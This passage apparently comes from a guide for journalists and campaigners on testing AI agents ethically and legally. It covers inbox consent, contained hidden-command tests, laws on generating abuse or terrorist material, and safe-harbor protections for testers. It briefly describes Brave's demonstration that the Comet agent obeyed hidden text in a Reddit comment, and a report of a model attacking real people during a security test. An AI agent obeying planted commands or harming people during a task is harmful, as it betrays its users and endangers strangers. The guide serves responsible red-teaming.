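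Inboxes are harder to test with because a real one contains other people's messages. A colleague can consent to an agent reading their email, but that consent doesn't cover a friend who wrote to them about a divorce. The tester should fill a new inbox with messages written for the test by people who know how the messages will be used. If colleagues lend their real accounts, they should agree in writing to what the agent may read, send, buy and delete, and be able to stop the test at any time.

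Tests with hidden commands can accidentally affect strangers. Brave's researchers used a Reddit comment to show that Comet would obey hidden text. Any other agent that visits a public page can read such a comment and might obey it. A newsroom should put its commands on its own page, protect the page with a password if the agent can still reach it, and delete the page afterwards. The commands should send data only to another account the newsroom owns.

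Somebody also has to watch the agent. The British government's AI Security Institute has seen a model attack real people during a security test. A newsroom that left its agent running unattended overnight would find it hard to blame the software for what the agent did.

### What nobody should generate

Testers must not test whether a model will produce sexual images of children. In Britain, making such an image is a crime if it looks like a photograph, even if a computer generated it. American federal law covers computer-generated images that people can't distinguish from photographs of real children, as well as some that are plainly artificial. Neither country has a general exception for journalists or campaigners who generate such images as a test. A prosecutor could treat the request as an attempted crime even if the model refused.

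Some countries, including Canada, also ban certain written sexual material about children. The McGill audit left out one category of harm for legal reasons. A newsroom that wants to repeat the Wall Street Journal's test of sexual role-play with supposed teenagers needs advice from a criminal lawyer in its own country before writing any prompts.

In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let ministers authorise AI companies and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can make child sexual abuse images. Until then, even a company testing its own model risked committing a crime. The plan would cover only organisations that ministers approve, so a newspaper could not rely on it to run its own tests without their approval. It can ask the authorised testers what they found, and ask companies whether they have let anyone test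 their models.

If such an image appears unexpectedly during another test, the tester should stop the run at once and not copy the image, take a screenshot or send it to an editor or the company. Any screen recording, usually the tester's best evidence, will also contain the image. The newsroom's lawyer should decide what happens to the recording and how to report the image to the police or an official hotline.

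The law on instructions for violence is less absolute. In Britain it is a crime to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but a reasonable excuse is a defence. Since 2019 the law has listed journalism and academic research as examples. It doesn't mention campaign groups, so a charity that got a chatbot to write an attack plan would have to persuade a court that its excuse was also reasonable. It might succeed, but it would be safer working with a newspaper or university from the start.

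### Promises not to sue

A safe harbor is a promise by a company, or a rule of law, that protects good-faith testers from lawsuits or bans. In March 2024 Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies for a legal safe harbor and a technical one. The legal one would stop a company from suing over good-faith research, and the technical one would stop it from closing or restricting researchers' accounts. Both would cover any fault in a model, including content that the terms of service forbid. In return, researchers would have to obey the law and follow the company's rules for reporting faults. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

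The legal promise could cover reporters, since it depends on what a tester does. The technical promise is less certain to cover them. Under the proposal, companies would either let trusted universities or non-profits decide which accounts to protect, or give suspended researchers a fair appeal. A newspaper might not want to explain an unpublished investigation to a university committee, so an appeal would probably suit it better.

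By February 2025, AI companies had made small changes in favor of outside researchers, according to *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "model issues research" and some academic work on safety. Anthropic had started paying people who found general methods of defeating its safeguards in a few very dangerous fields. Cohere, a Canadian AI company, allowed stress tests but made no explicit legal promise. Most other protection covered only traditional security flaws, such as those that let someone break into accounts. Meta kept the sole right to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

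In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that runs schemes for reporting security flaws, published standard terms for research on AI. A company that adopts them agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorised, not to sue over it, and to waive any conflicting terms of service. It also agrees to support researchers if someone else takes action against them over authorised work. The terms are better than those most AI companies have written for themselves, but they bind only companies that adopt them and cover only systems those companies control.

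Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, promise to give some independent evaluators free access to their most powerful models. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules when testing and publishing. A company can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. The chapter covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, so it is of little use to a group that wants to test whether an agent overspends.

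| Protection | Who is clearly covered | Journalists and campaigners |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 proposal | Good-faith researchers who follow the reporting rules | Probably from lawsuits; less certainly from bans |
| OpenAI's safe harbor, as of early 2025 | Security researchers, and some academics who study safety | Unclear, unless they work with an academic |
| Anthropic's payments, as of early 2025 | People who find general ways round safeguards in a few fields | Of little use for ordinary consumer tests |
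| HackerOne's terms | Good-faith researchers, at companies that have adopted them | In principle, since the terms depend on conduct |
| The EU code | Evaluators who meet a company's published criteria | Only if the company accepts them |

A journalist should read the reporting rules before relying on any of these. Schemes that pay people for reporting faults often require them to keep the details confidential until the company agrees to publication, so a reporter who accepts the money may not be free to publish the story without the company's permission.

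A safe harbor from an agent's maker also doesn't bind the sites the agent visits. If OpenAI promises not to sue a tester, Amazon can still sue when the tester's agent shops on its site. HackerOne's promise of support would help a little, but only Amazon can waive its own terms.

Legislation could close that gap and may be the only way to do so. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre report that several companies told them they would not change their policies until the government required it. Torney asked Congress for a law protecting good-faith testers from claims over terms of service and computer fraud, and from retaliation such as suspensions and subpoenas.

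But the first exception Torney suggested companies could write into their terms was for "nonprofit and academic researchers". That would protect Common Sense but not the Wall Street Journal, which belongs to a public company. In the request to Congress, Torney proposed defining legitimate research by its intent, its methods and how responsibly the tester discloses the results. That definition is much better, because a reporter at a commercial newspaper could meet it by using consenting participants, keeping the agent away from strangers' accounts and warning the company before publication.
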